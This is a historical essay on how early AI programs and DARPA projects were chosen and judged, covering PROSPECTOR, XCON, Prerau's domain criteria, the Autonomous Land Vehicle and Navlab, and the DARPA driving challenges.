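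PROSPECTOR is famous mainly for one deposit of molybdenum, a metal used to strengthen steel. On its page for the 1978 paper *PROSPECTOR*, by Hart, Duda and Einaudi, SRI credits the program with predicting a "hitherto unknown" deposit in Washington State. The story has grown in retelling. The *PROSPECTOR* entry in the glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Humans at the Heart of Algorithms* dates the discovery to 1984 and values it at $100 million.

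Given the history of the site, Mount Tolman, PROSPECTOR could at most have predicted ore in a part of it that earlier drilling had missed. Western Mining History's *Mount Tolman*, which reproduces US Geological Survey records, dates the discovery to 1912. One mining company drilled 45,000 feet there between 1964 and 1976. Another, AMAX, took over in 1978 and by the end of 1980 had drilled almost 387,000 feet and spent over $10 million on drilling alone. Predicting ore that earlier drilling had missed would still be useful, and drilling is a better test than a panel's opinion. But a single success is little evidence of how often PROSPECTOR would have sent a company to drill in the wrong place.

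The supposed $100 million is even less firm. It can only be an estimate of what the ore might be worth, because AMAX never opened its mine. The company gave up its lease in 1982, two years before the glossary's date for the discovery. Western Mining History reports that AMAX and the Colville tribes, who owned the land, couldn't agree when mining should start, while The Seattle Times' *Tribes weigh values against opportunities* (2006) blames a crash in the price of molybdenum. Both may be right, since a low price is a reason to delay. When the tribes voted in 2006 on whether to lift a ban on mining, early returns reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Mining vote falling short* were 457 to 171 against lifting it.

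PROSPECTOR had a later use on a different task. *Prospector II* describes a successor that helped geologists in the late 1980s assess the mineral resources of whole regions. Public geological surveys need such assessments whether or not anyone digs a mine.

### XCON and the money it saved

R1 was the most commercially successful of the early systems. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it in 1978 for Digital Equipment Corporation, which called it XCON. Digital sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and an order might leave out a cable or include more components than a cabinet could hold. XCON turned each order into a complete specification. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* explains that Digital had first tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job.

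XCON works forward from the facts of the order, the opposite direction to MYCIN, and applies whichever rules fit. One rule might add a disk controller because the order includes a disk, and another might then add a cable because there is now a controller. The program continues until the specification is complete. By 1986, according to Middlesex University, it was 95–98% accurate and had processed 80,000 orders.

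Middlesex University puts XCON's savings at $25 million a year, while *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year* (1986) puts them at $40 million. Neither shows the calculation. Middlesex also says XCON had processed 80,000 orders in total by 1986, while the other account says it processed 80,000 a year. If it processed 80,000 a year, the savings come to between $310 and $500 an order. If it took six years to process that many, it averaged about 13,000 a year, and the savings come to between $1,900 and $3,000 an order. The figures probably came from Digital, which had the best data on its orders but also had an interest in reporting large savings.

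A firmer estimate would need the error rate before and after XCON, the cost of correcting a wrong order, and the salaries of the people who maintained the program. Those salaries may have been substantial, because Digital's engineers had to keep changing the rules as its products changed. Middlesex University mentions expensive rewriting, and McDermott and a colleague subtitled their 1984 progress report "Four Years in the Trenches". Still, Digital used XCON every day for years, which is better evidence of its value than either savings figure. Of the four early systems, XCON also came closest to a full pilot.

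### Prerau's criteria for choosing a domain

By the mid-1980s many companies wanted an expert system like XCON and had to decide what it should do. David Prerau worked on this question during a major expert-system project at GTE Laboratories, the research arm of a telephone company. His paper *Selection of an Appropriate Domain for an Expert System* (1985) lists some fifty attributes of a good domain.

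Many of the criteria for choosing an expert system's domain concern tractability. The task should take a specialist between a few minutes and a few hours, and several hundred rules should be enough to cover it. The specialist should be clearly better at it than an amateur and able to explain how they do it. If ordinary programming can do the job, the company should use that instead.

Another attribute is a significant return for the company, preferably a measurable one, because otherwise "it is harder to demonstrate success to skeptics". Users should also welcome the system, and its rules should not embarrass anyone, for example by revealing that the company treats some customers better than others.

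Prerau was wary of technology pull. He thought a project should aim either for a system that people will use or for a major advance in expert-system technology, because aiming for both is harder. He also preferred tasks similar to one that an expert system had already handled. This is sensible advice for a company with one project to get right, but if every company follows it, the bias in which domains are chosen will make expert systems look more widely useful than they are.

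Slagle and Wick (1988), in *A Method for Evaluating Candidate Expert System Applications*, turned an extended version of Prerau's list into a calculation. They weighted each of 40 features by importance (w) and rated each proposed domain from 0 to 10 on how fully it had each feature (v). The domain's score is the weighted average, Σwv / Σw. They illustrated the method with two proposals that companies had brought to them, one for a program to help inspect concrete dams and the other for a program to match a dating service's clients.

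| Feature | Weight | Dam inspection | Dating service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients agree that the payoff is high | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Task requires no common sense | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Experts agree on good solutions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Expert does not need physical skills | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Expert does not feel threatened | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Program fits smoothly into the workplace | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Score over all 40 features | 285 in total | 9.30 | 7.00 |

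Dam inspection passes easily. The knowledge is specialised, experts agree about it, and the power company wanted less experienced inspectors to be able to do the work. The main drawback is that an inspector has to judge cracks and discoloration by eye. The dating service did badly mainly because its staff distrusted the idea and thought their clients would too. The later popularity of online dating suggests they were wrong about the clients, but a program the staff refused to use would still have failed.

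A proposal that Slagle and Wick considered fatally flawed still scored 7 out of 10, because a low value on one feature has little effect on an average over 40. If the dam project had needed a great deal of common sense, its value for that feature might have fallen from 10 to 0, but its overall score would have dropped by only 100/285, or 0.35. Slagle and Wick therefore added a rule to discard any domain that scores 3 or less on an important essential feature, unless a change to the project can raise the value. The dating service narrowly passed even this rule, with a 4 for payoff.

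The criteria are most useful for ruling out certain kinds of problem, such as tasks that need common sense. In his slides for *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1990), McCarthy defined common sense as the combination of knowledge and reasoning needed to behave successfully in complex environments. He had earlier given the example of MYCIN, a program that had rules about bacteria and drugs but none about what it takes to keep a person alive. For a patient with cholera, it might prescribe two weeks of antibiotics, which would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration first.

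The criteria also exclude tasks where experts dispute the answer. Suppose a company wants a program to recommend jobs that would make a junior manager well-rounded. Senior managers will disagree about what "well-rounded" means, and none can show that the others are wrong. The engineers could turn one manager's opinions into rules, but the other managers would have no reason to accept the program's advice.

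Finally, the criteria exclude fields where knowledge changes quickly. Prerau observed that people often suggest expert systems for very new fields, which may have no real experts yet. In such a field, the rules may be out of date before the engineers have finished collecting them.

Two of the most famous expert systems worked in domains that fit these criteria poorly. MYCIN did well in a domain where specialists frequently rejected one another's prescriptions, and XCON made money although Digital's products kept changing. Prerau did allow for changes that could be handled by revising individual rules, and perhaps most of Digital's were of that sort, though the revisions took effort. The criteria are better seen as a list of likely difficulties than as a test of what is possible. They nevertheless became standard advice. The University of Texas at Austin's *Choosing a Domain* taught students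 to avoid common-sense reasoning and look for a large payoff, especially for a first system. ARIA's 2024 call for fields with many moving parts but little unsolved science followed a similar logic.

### What became of the early systems

Even a well-chosen domain didn't guarantee that a company would keep using its system. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) followed up commercial systems from the early and mid-1980s that had appeared in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and most of the rest had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. The industry had also disappointed investors. Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market, but the actual market was about a tenth of that.

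Gill concluded that most of the abandoned systems were dropped mainly for managerial reasons, not because they had failed technically or economically. Users didn't accept the system, its developers left, the company struggled to move from development to maintenance, or its priorities changed. This supports Prerau's inclusion of criteria about users and management alongside the technical ones.

Managerial and technical failures can be hard to tell apart, however. If a company can't maintain a system after two engineers leave, one reason may be that nobody else can understand its rules. Developers and managers who answer a survey may also be more willing to blame reorganisations than their own program. A catalogue probably over-represents systems that companies were proud of, so fewer than a third of all early systems may have lasted.

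When d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British companies for the government's Alvey programme of computing research, they found that the expert systems in use were relatively simple in form and scope. They saw this as a possible strength, since simple systems could correct executives' misconceptions, but they wanted companies to treat these systems as a step towards more significant applications.

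### Did commercial success stand in for progress in AI?

Expert systems let researchers show results in new ways, by counting a program's rules, measuring its agreement with specialists and calculating the money it saved. Arguably, because companies chose the domains, these figures came to stand for progress in AI, much as tournament results did in chess.

The argument is strongest for financial savings. Prerau made a measurable payoff one of the criteria for choosing a domain, so projects that followed the criteria would tend to produce savings figures. *R1 and Beyond*, an account by a researcher who moved from a university to Digital, describes very different expectations and rewards in industry. But savings depend as much on the customer as on the program. If Digital had sold a tenth as many computers, XCON would have saved roughly a tenth as much, even though the program would have been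 just as intelligent.

Agreement with specialists is closer to a scientific measure, but it makes it hard to show that a program is better than the specialists judging it. This measure was most useful where physical evidence could eventually settle the matter, such as the known structure of a compound or the results of drilling. In medicine the equivalent would have been whether patients recovered, which the MYCIN study didn't measure.

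Rule counts are the least informative of the three. A program may have more rules because it can do more, because its domain is messier or because its engineers organised it badly. If Digital doubled its range of products, XCON might need twice as many rules to do the same job equally well. But the number of rules was easy to report, and DARPA soon used it in planning military expert systems.

None of these measures explains why a program succeeds. Cohen and Howe (1988), in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, argued that evaluation should show how and why a method works, so that other researchers can build on it. Yu and colleagues had suggested reasons for MYCIN's strong performance, including its detailed knowledge of meningitis, its systematic approach and its up-to-date information, but they didn't test these reasons, for example by removing half the rules and repeating the evaluation.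 If knowledge was the main reason, the result supports Feigenbaum's theory, and MYCIN's score on meningitis is weak evidence of how well it would perform in a domain for which nobody has written the rules.

It is much less clear that people at the time mistook commercial success for general intelligence, or that the mistake held research back. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, did blame the flamboyant terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert system" for encouraging unrealistic expectations, but they were AI researchers publishing in a leading computing journal, and they responded with case studies and more realistic guidelines. Slagle and Wick, who also wanted realistic expectations, told companies to leave problems that needed common sense to research projects. One such project, Douglas Lenat's Cyc, was already trying to write common-sense knowledge into a computer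 because expert systems lacked it. Here the limits of a commercial technology seem to have prompted basic research.

A narrow system can also be worth building simply because it is useful. Digital needed complete orders, and a program that provided them was a success whether or not it advanced the theory of intelligence. It would be a mistake, though, to treat that success as evidence about tasks that the selection criteria were designed to exclude.

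The early systems also showed researchers that expert knowledge was hard to acquire and keep current. Specialists often can't describe how they reach a decision. Slagle and Wick warned against relying on experts who were also teachers, because such experts tended to tutor the engineers instead of revealing how they solved problems themselves. Once the engineers had the rules, they had to keep them correct as products, drugs and staff changed. Digital's engineers found this difficult enough that they began developing RIME, a tool to help them acquire knowledge for their systems. The difficulty of keeping rules correct would not have been so clear in chess, where the rules stay the same.

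## Strategic Computing and the choice of domains to pull research forward

In October 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a programme to build machines that could see, understand speech and make plans. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million on it in the first five years. Companies usually gave expert systems jobs that existing methods could handle, but DARPA chose three military applications that needed new methods, hoping researchers would invent them.

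An autonomous vehicle would drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, inspect a target and report back. A pilot's associate would monitor an aircraft's systems, assess threats and help the pilot change plans in flight. A battle management system would help naval commanders estimate the enemy's strength and compare possible responses.

All three needed expert systems far more powerful than any in use. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, reports DARPA's estimate that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 rules a second. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. To interpret what its cameras saw, the vehicle would also need a computer that carried out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times as many as existing machines. The figure of 6,500 rules is surprisingly precise,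 given that nobody yet knew how to build the vehicle, but the estimates show how large an advance DARPA was asking for.

### The eight selection factors

The plan itself, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), lists eight factors behind the choice of applications. The right-hand column below classifies them.

| What the application should do | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Greatly increase military capability in realistic future combat | Payoff |
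| Demand an ambitious but feasible level of vision, speech or another intelligent function | Research value and feasibility |
| Produce new engineering knowledge in areas such as planning, learning and navigation | Research value |
| Test the technology at a realistic scale, in case laboratory results don't hold up | Research value |
| Provide a stable, accessible and visible place to experiment | Research value and feasibility |
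| Use the equipment and experienced staff of an existing military programme | Feasibility |
| Help make up a mix that involves the army, navy and air force | Support from the services |
| Offer a good way to transfer the technology to the services | Support from the services |

DARPA said it had weighted these factors, but the list gives no weights, so we cannot tell how the three applications scored. The biggest difference from Prerau's advice to companies is that DARPA counted difficulty in an application's favour. DARPA also wanted each application both to be useful and to advance the technology, a combination Prerau advised against.

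Two of the factors contained conflicting requirements. An application had to be ambitious but feasible, so much depended on who judged feasibility. It also had to be both suitable for experiments and visible. Experiments often fail, and visible failures could threaten the programme's funding from Congress.

### Kahn, Cooper and the need for named applications

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, conceived Strategic Computing. He wanted to fund a broad "technology base" of better chips, new computer designs and AI. He was sure that useful applications would follow but thought nobody could predict which ones or when. He compared the demand for predictions to asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find. His first proposal, in September 1982, would have cost around $700 million over six years, and he expected only one or two specific applications to make progress in that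 time.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, agreed that the research was worthwhile but didn't believe he could sell it in this form. When he sounded out members of Congress, they were friendly but wanted a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Cooper argued that a technology base meant little to people outside computing, whereas a robot scout with a delivery date gave them something to judge. He had directed a NASA space centre, and Kahn's colleagues complained that he was managing research as NASA had managed the moon landings. They thought fixed steps and dates suited engineering projects, where people know roughly how to reach the goal, but not research.

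In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had a new recruit, the computer scientist Lynn Conway, rewrite the plan. In Kahn's version, better chips made better computers possible, which made AI possible, which might lead to applications. In the new version, the applications came first and determined what everybody else had to build.

The budget reflected Kahn's view more than the wording did. DARPA planned to spend $295 million in the first three years, including $159 million (54%) on the technology base and $48 million (16%) on applications. Most of the rest was for shared equipment and services. So Cooper's applications justified a programme that would, at least at first, spend most of its money on Kahn's priorities.

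Roland and Shiman point out a timing problem that neither man solved. DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research that was supposed to make them possible. An engineer designing a vehicle in 1984 can't plan around a computer that somebody may invent in 1988. But if the engineer uses parts already on sale, the vehicle creates little demand for new ones.

The choice of a land vehicle was partly an accident. Kahn had proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have been simple to control and would have had no terrain to cross or obstacles to avoid. It would mainly have needed to plan and to interpret data from sonar and other sensors. But the navy was already doing highly classified research on underwater navigation, so Kahn reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the army. This made computer vision the most important technology in the project, although vision was one of the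 hardest problems in AI.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager behind the Autonomous Land Vehicle, deliberately set it a demanding timetable. He asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve by when, then "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly thought too easy and the researchers thought too hard. Leighty and Lane (1985), in *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles*, listed a demonstration for every year to 1990:

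- In 1985 the vehicle would follow 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h.
- In 1986 it would avoid small obstacles on a road at up to 20 km/h.
- In 1987 it would plan and drive a 5 km route across open desert.
- By 1990 it would drive 20 km through woodland and 50 km on roads.

In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract, worth $10.6 million, to the aerospace company Martin Marietta, with the University of Maryland supplying the first vision software. A few months later it added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one originally scheduled. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may have wanted it to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin's engineers had no time to try experimental technology, so they built the vehicle mostly from parts they could buy. It was a white box on eight wheels, ten feet high, with a video camera on top.

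The vehicle followed a road in four steps:

1. A computer sharpened the colour pictures from the camera and looked for the edges of the road.
2. It calculated a series of points along the middle of the road and placed them on a three-dimensional grid.
3. A second program compared these points with earlier ones. If they looked unreliable, it replaced them with an estimate from stored data.
4. A third program steered along the points, using a compass and distance counters to correct the vehicle's course.

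In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds at Martin's test site near Denver. It used its vision system to drive 870 of those metres (86%) and drove the rest without it. The pass mark was 75%. Its average speed was therefore about 3.5 km/h, although Leighty and Lane give 5 km/h. DARPA claimed that this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before.

The demonstration in November 1985 was harder. The vehicle had to reach 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp bend at 3 km/h, stop at a T-junction, turn round and drive back. This time it was not allowed to drive blind. Martin added a stored map of the roads and a laser scanner to measure distances. The vehicle passed, though it behaved erratically. According to Leighty and Lane, it needed 1.75 seconds to process each picture at that stage. At 10 km/h it would have travelled almost five metres in that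 time.

#### Light, shadow and the car park

The vision system's performance varied from day to day. It could usually tell tarmac from the dirt beside the road, but not when other vehicles had carried dirt onto the tarmac. It also had trouble with tree shadows, repair patches and, in autumn, the glitter of low sun on polished pebbles in the road surface.

Maryland's researchers found that no single program could follow every road. Their first program worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed the ground was flat. A third program could handle hills but not curves, and a fourth could handle both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers.

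Meanwhile the schedule became tighter. In December 1985 DARPA added an annual review at which Martin had to preview the technology for the next demonstration, and Kelly invited reporters to watch some of the runs. Preparations for the demonstration of June 1986 began six months ahead, and Martin carried out more than 400 tests in the last two months. (Roland and Shiman also write that the vehicle had driven 100,000 miles by April 1986. That is probably a mistake. At 10 km/h it would have taken about 16,000 hours, which is longer than the vehicle had existed.)

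Under this pressure, Martin concentrated on what the next demonstration required. The best-known example is an obstacle-avoidance program by Advanced Decision Systems, one of Martin's partners. Roland and Shiman write that the company couldn't test the program in a car park because it worked only on roads. A Good Science Project article about the three applications, which relies heavily on Roland and Shiman, says slightly differently that the program worked on the demonstration roads but not in a car park. Roland and Shiman's version is less damning, since a program written for roads may reasonably look for road edges, although a scout vehicle meant to cross open country can't depend on them.

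The fifth selection factor was a place to experiment that was also visible, and researchers outside Martin were supposed to test their own ideas on the vehicle. This failed in practice because the vehicle was nearly always in use for the next demonstration. It was also in Denver, far from most of the researchers, and Martin's computers did not run Unix, the operating system most researchers used. Martin also had no connection to ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, over which they could have sent their programs.

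Even without these obstacles, most of the researchers could not have contributed to the first demonstrations. DARPA had hired Martin before it finished the contracts for vision research. Carnegie Mellon University received its contract in January 1985 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in August. The November demonstration was meant to pull forward the work of three other groups as well, but they did not receive contracts until 1986.

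#### The end of the vehicle

The vehicle improved greatly in its last two years. By 1987 Martin had installed new computers, including one from Strategic Computing's own research, and had reorganised the software so other teams could add to it more easily. That summer researchers from Hughes, another aerospace company, used the vehicle to test their planning software. The vehicle chose its own route across country from a digital map and drove around gullies, bushes and rocks, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. In November it averaged 14 km/h on the road and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h. It was roughly a year behind schedule on avoiding obstacles but had made a start on desert driving.

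The day after the November demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said Martin spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to combine for a demonstration. Kanade's university had a competing vehicle, but Martin's earlier behaviour supports his criticism. DARPA dropped the remaining demonstrations and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed. Few wanted it, and many preferred to take recorded images back to their laboratories. The test bed would also have cost $3–4 million a year. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

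Roland and Shiman also blame the army's lack of interest. The army had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that DARPA's was huge, slow and white, and would make an easy target. Leighty and Lane, who worked for the army, instead describe a partnership in which the army's tank command would adapt DARPA's technology for its own demonstrations. They write that the soldiers had asked for such vehicles while the laboratories thought the technology immature. Both accounts may be accurate. FMC and General Dynamics were developing two remotely driven vehicles that used parts of the software, and both ran successfully in 1986. But the army did not share the cost of DARPA's vehicle, so it had little reason to defend it.

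### Navlab, a vehicle for slow experiments

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, expected Martin to be too busy for experiments, so from the start he paid Carnegie Mellon to test road-following on its own small robot. He also wanted to see "what a university could do with a lot less money". The robot soon proved too small for all the researchers' sensors, and it had to exchange data with computers elsewhere over a slow radio link. In May 1985 the researchers proposed converting a Chevrolet van, later called Navlab, with room for the computers and the graduate students who programmed them.

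Carnegie Mellon offered to build two vans for less than $1.2 million and up to three more for $265,000 each, so that other universities could have one. Congress then cut DARPA's budget, and only one van was built. The van was still far cheaper than Martin's vehicle, whose first phase cost over $13 million, though that sum also paid for software and demonstrations.

In early tests Navlab moved at 10 centimetres a second, about a tenth of the speed of Martin's vehicle in its first demonstration. This slowness helped research. If a new way of dividing an image into road and background took 20 seconds, Navlab would travel two metres before the result was ready. Martin's vehicle, at 10 km/h, would travel 56 metres and probably leave the road. Martin therefore had to reject slow methods, however accurate, while Carnegie Mellon could try them and wait for faster computers.

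Carnegie Mellon's researchers also simplified their surroundings. When they first tested in a Pittsburgh park, their cameras could not reliably detect the edges of the grey paths and sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, so they marked the edges with masking tape. But they could treat the tape as a temporary aid, because nobody had invited reporters to watch the tests.

The two vehicle projects stayed connected after they were separated. Carnegie Mellon gave Martin a route planner, an obstacle detector and a library of image-processing programs, and Martin enrolled one of its employees as a student there to follow the research. Ohlander's wider plan, for Carnegie Mellon to combine the work of all the vision contractors, worked less well. The university's researchers found that programs written elsewhere were hard to fit together and often failed outside the laboratory, so they wrote most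 of what they needed themselves.

Work on Navlab continued after Strategic Computing ended. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, published a neural network that learned to steer from images of roads. The Good Science Project recounts that a later Navlab drove from Washington, D.C. to San Diego in 1995, steering itself for 98% of the way, nine years before DARPA's first desert race. Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit, because later Navlabs had other funding and much better computers. The programme had also discounted neural networks, according to Roland and Shiman, but it had paid for a vehicle on which a student could try one.

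### The Pilot's Associate and battle management

The air force was much keener on the Pilot's Associate than the army was on the land vehicle. Air force engineers supervised the work, and two teams led by the aircraft makers Lockheed and McDonnell paid half the costs in the hope of winning a large fighter contract. The design had five expert systems, one each for the mission plan, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding threats, tactics and communication with the pilot.

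Lockheed's team gave an impressive demonstration in a simulator in March 1988. Its system coped with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new plan and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack. According to the Good Science Project, the system needed 180 minutes to process a 30-minute flight, so it was six times too slow for a real cockpit. That was acceptable for a prototype, since the team expected faster computers.

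DARPA then changed the project's goal after a presidential commission recommended that the agency build more prototypes for military use. It ordered the team to produce a working system for an existing aircraft with the computers already available. Carl Lizza, an air force officer who helped manage the project, recalled that the team lost the freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail". The team switched to a more conservative software design to make the system fast enough. The final demonstration in 1992 was officially an "unqualified success", but Lizza considered the project a failure, and no such system was in operational use by the end of the decade.

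The change of goal was probably not the only cause. In a 1991 paper quoted by the Good Science Project, Lizza and the project's chief engineer, Sheila Banks, wrote that they had often needed technology that did not exist, including good ways to reason with uncertain information and to model what a pilot intends. Lockheed's expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, so its team invented a useful graph of plans and goals from which the system could infer what the pilot was trying to do.

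Battle management was the clearest success of the three. DARPA and the navy set up a test room near Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The first expert system tracked which ships were ready for duty and suggested which to send. By 1987 it took 90 minutes to do work that had taken the staff about 15 hours.

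That tenfold saving is good evidence that the system was useful, though it doesn't show whether its suggestions were better than the staff's. The navy found a related system for an aircraft carrier useful enough to take on a six-month voyage, although it couldn't keep up with events in real time. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearance, so they had to write it with invented data and wait for the navy to report how it performed with real data.

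Battle management succeeded largely because its problem was tractable. Fleet staff already had the data in electronic form, followed known procedures and could wait an hour for an answer, whereas the land vehicle had to interpret a new image every second or two. The navy's system did use new research, notably a program that could interpret about 5,000 words of typed English and naval terms, but its task was much closer than the vehicle's to what expert systems could already do.

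### Did the applications pull research forward?

The applications probably brought in money for computer vision. The Good Science Project states that DARPA's budget for the field rose from $2–3 million a year to $8–9 million. The exact increase is uncertain because Roland and Shiman put the total spent on this research by 1984 at just over $4 million, which is too little for a programme that had been running at $2–3 million a year since the mid-1970s. But a large rise is plausible, since DARPA signed contracts for about a dozen new vision projects. Some of this money might have come anyway, because Kahn's first proposal had included vision. But if DARPA had chosen an underwater vehicle as an application, it would have had less reason to favour vision.

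It is harder to show that the applications improved the research. Roland and Shiman conclude that the land vehicle "stifled" technology instead of pulling it, and that its money might have been better spent on the technology base. The Good Science Project, working largely from their evidence, considers the vehicle a strong pull that may have done more for research than the other two applications combined. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge Martin's demonstrations alone or the whole vision programme. Martin's demonstrations contributed little to research for most of their three years. The programme as a whole did better, but mainly because Ohlander had given Carnegie Mellon a separate vehicle.

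The demonstrations did draw on new work when a suitable method was almost ready. For example, the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan had already built a prototype laser scanner with DARPA's money. Martin needed better information about the road for the November 1985 demonstration, so it installed the scanner and discovered that the device could find the road's edges as well as obstacles. Carnegie Mellon's software was similarly added to the vehicle in 1986, once it had been written and the two groups were working closely together.

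The demonstrations were about six months apart, and they crowded out new work that needed longer. An engineer who tried an unfinished method in a demonstration risked a public failure. The pass marks made this worse because they rewarded speed and distance. A program that interpreted the scene much better but took ten times as long would have been judged worse.

Strategic Computing's work on speech recognition suggests that the way a programme tests success affects how much the research advances. Speech researchers largely met the goals set in 1983, while vision was one of the programme's biggest disappointments. DARPA tested speech systems on unfamiliar recordings, so a better score usually meant a better method, whereas Martin could pass by making its vehicle better at driving one familiar road. Speech researchers therefore had fewer ways to succeed without advancing their field, though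 the comparison isn't conclusive because vision also needed far more computing power.

Demonstrations can also help research by exposing what doesn't work. Outdoor driving quickly showed that a road-following program could succeed in the laboratory and fail outside because of pebbles, and that different roads needed different programs. Carnegie Mellon's researchers were still reaching the same conclusion in 1991. These problems would not have appeared in an easier domain. Yet Martin could still make the task easier by driving on its own test road, with a stored map and a program that assumed flat ground. Even in a difficult domain, a demonstration can therefore make a programme's methods look better than they are.

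## The DARPA driving challenges and how rules define progress

In February 2003, almost fifteen years after it cancelled the Autonomous Land Vehicle, DARPA held a conference in Los Angeles for anyone who wanted to build a self-driving vehicle. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed the Mojave Desert fastest, provided it took less than ten hours. Teams had to find their own money, and the rules barred federal funds.

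Congress prompted the choice of both driving and a prize. A defence act for 2001 set a goal of making one-third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and another law allowed DARPA to award prizes. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), written for Congress, argues that with so little time a prize was the quickest and cheapest way to bring in new people and ideas. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports that more than a decade of military funding under ordinary contracts had produced only a few slow and clumsy prototypes by 2002.

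DARPA's contest didn't quite match the goal in the act. The act refers to "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle that a soldier steered from a distance would have counted, but DARPA banned remote control. DARPA's 2003 draft *Rules* give the purpose as promoting unmanned combat vehicles, but DARPA later described its desert course as typical of supply missions, so even a perfect run would have been weak evidence about combat vehicles.

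DARPA also decided which part of the driving problem would count as progress. Its report to Congress contains a diagram with speed on one axis and the difficulty of navigation on the other. Most researchers were trying to solve harder navigation problems at very low speeds, as Carnegie Mellon had done with Navlab, and expected faster computers to speed up their vehicles later. DARPA instead kept navigation as easy as possible, with a rough road and closely spaced points to follow, and asked for an average of 15 to 20 mph.

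### The three races

DARPA held two desert races and then a third contest, the Urban Challenge, on the streets of a disused air force base in California. The results below come from DARPA's 2004 report, its report to Congress on the second race (DARPA, 2006), and its website on the third contest.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of town streets |
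| Pass mark | Finish in under 10 hours | Finish in under 10 hours | Finish in under 6 hours, obeying traffic law |
| First prize | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Finalists | 15 (2 withdrew) | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 (4 within the limit) | 6 |
| Best result | 7.4 miles, by Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm | 6 h 53 min, by Stanford's Stanley | First place for Carnegie Mellon's Boss, in just over 4 hours |

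Four of the 13 vehicles in the 2004 challenge never left the start area, including one that circled the wrong way. Sandstorm went furthest, then left the road on a mountain bend and got caught on a bank of earth. Another vehicle got stuck on a rock the size of a football.

DARPA reported that the lead story after the 2005 race was how much the vehicles had improved in 19 months. Finishing the course was an advance, but comparing Sandstorm's 7 miles in 2004 with the 132 miles completed in 2005 exaggerates it. In 2004 the hills came early, and three of the four best vehicles stopped on slopes between miles 5 and 8. The 2005 course began on a flat, dry lake bed, and its steepest descent came at the end. A vehicle no better than Sandstorm might have driven much further on the 2005 course.

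DARPA set speed limits of 10 to 40 mph along the 2005 course, and a vehicle driving exactly at those limits would have finished in about six hours. Stanley's winning time was within an hour of that. DARPA called the race largely a contest of software, since all the vehicles were mechanically capable of finishing.

Speed mattered less in the 2007 Urban Challenge. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) describes 150 DARPA officials judging the vehicles using the California Driver Handbook. Stanford's car, Junior, crossed the finish line a minute before Carnegie Mellon's Boss, but Boss won after the officials compared running times and traffic offences overnight.

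The Urban Challenge nearly went without cash prizes. The Register's *Feds pony up $3.5m for robot race* (2006) reports that new legislation had blocked them until a Pentagon official gave approval. DARPA had also changed how it paid for the work. When it announced the contest, it offered selected teams up to $1 million each for development, in return for some rights to the technology (DARPA, 2006). The contest was therefore partly a set of research contracts, so its results are harder to credit to the prize alone.

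### What each rule required and what it let teams ignore

In the desert races, teams received the route as a list of coordinates, so no vehicle had to choose a route or work out where a track led. The vehicles did have to work out their position by satellite, keep going when the signal dropped out, and avoid obstacles. In 2005 DARPA released the course only two hours before the start so that nobody could rehearse it. Stored data could still help, and one technique that DARPA's reviewers singled out in 2004 was planning with several terabytes of information about the terrain.

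The time limit pushed teams towards sensors that could detect things far ahead, because faster vehicles need more distance to stop. A vehicle's stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the rate of braking. *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues) gives a delay of about 0.3 seconds for Stanford's 2007 car. If that car brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 1.2 metres to stop from 5 mph and 22 metres from 30 mph.

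Stanley's lasers could be used to assess the terrain only a little over 20 metres ahead. To allow faster driving, its software used smooth ground found with the lasers to learn what such ground looked like in camera images, then searched the images for more of it further away. Vehicles had to average 13 mph to finish within the time limit, which ruled out slow methods, as the pass marks for the Autonomous Land Vehicle had done.

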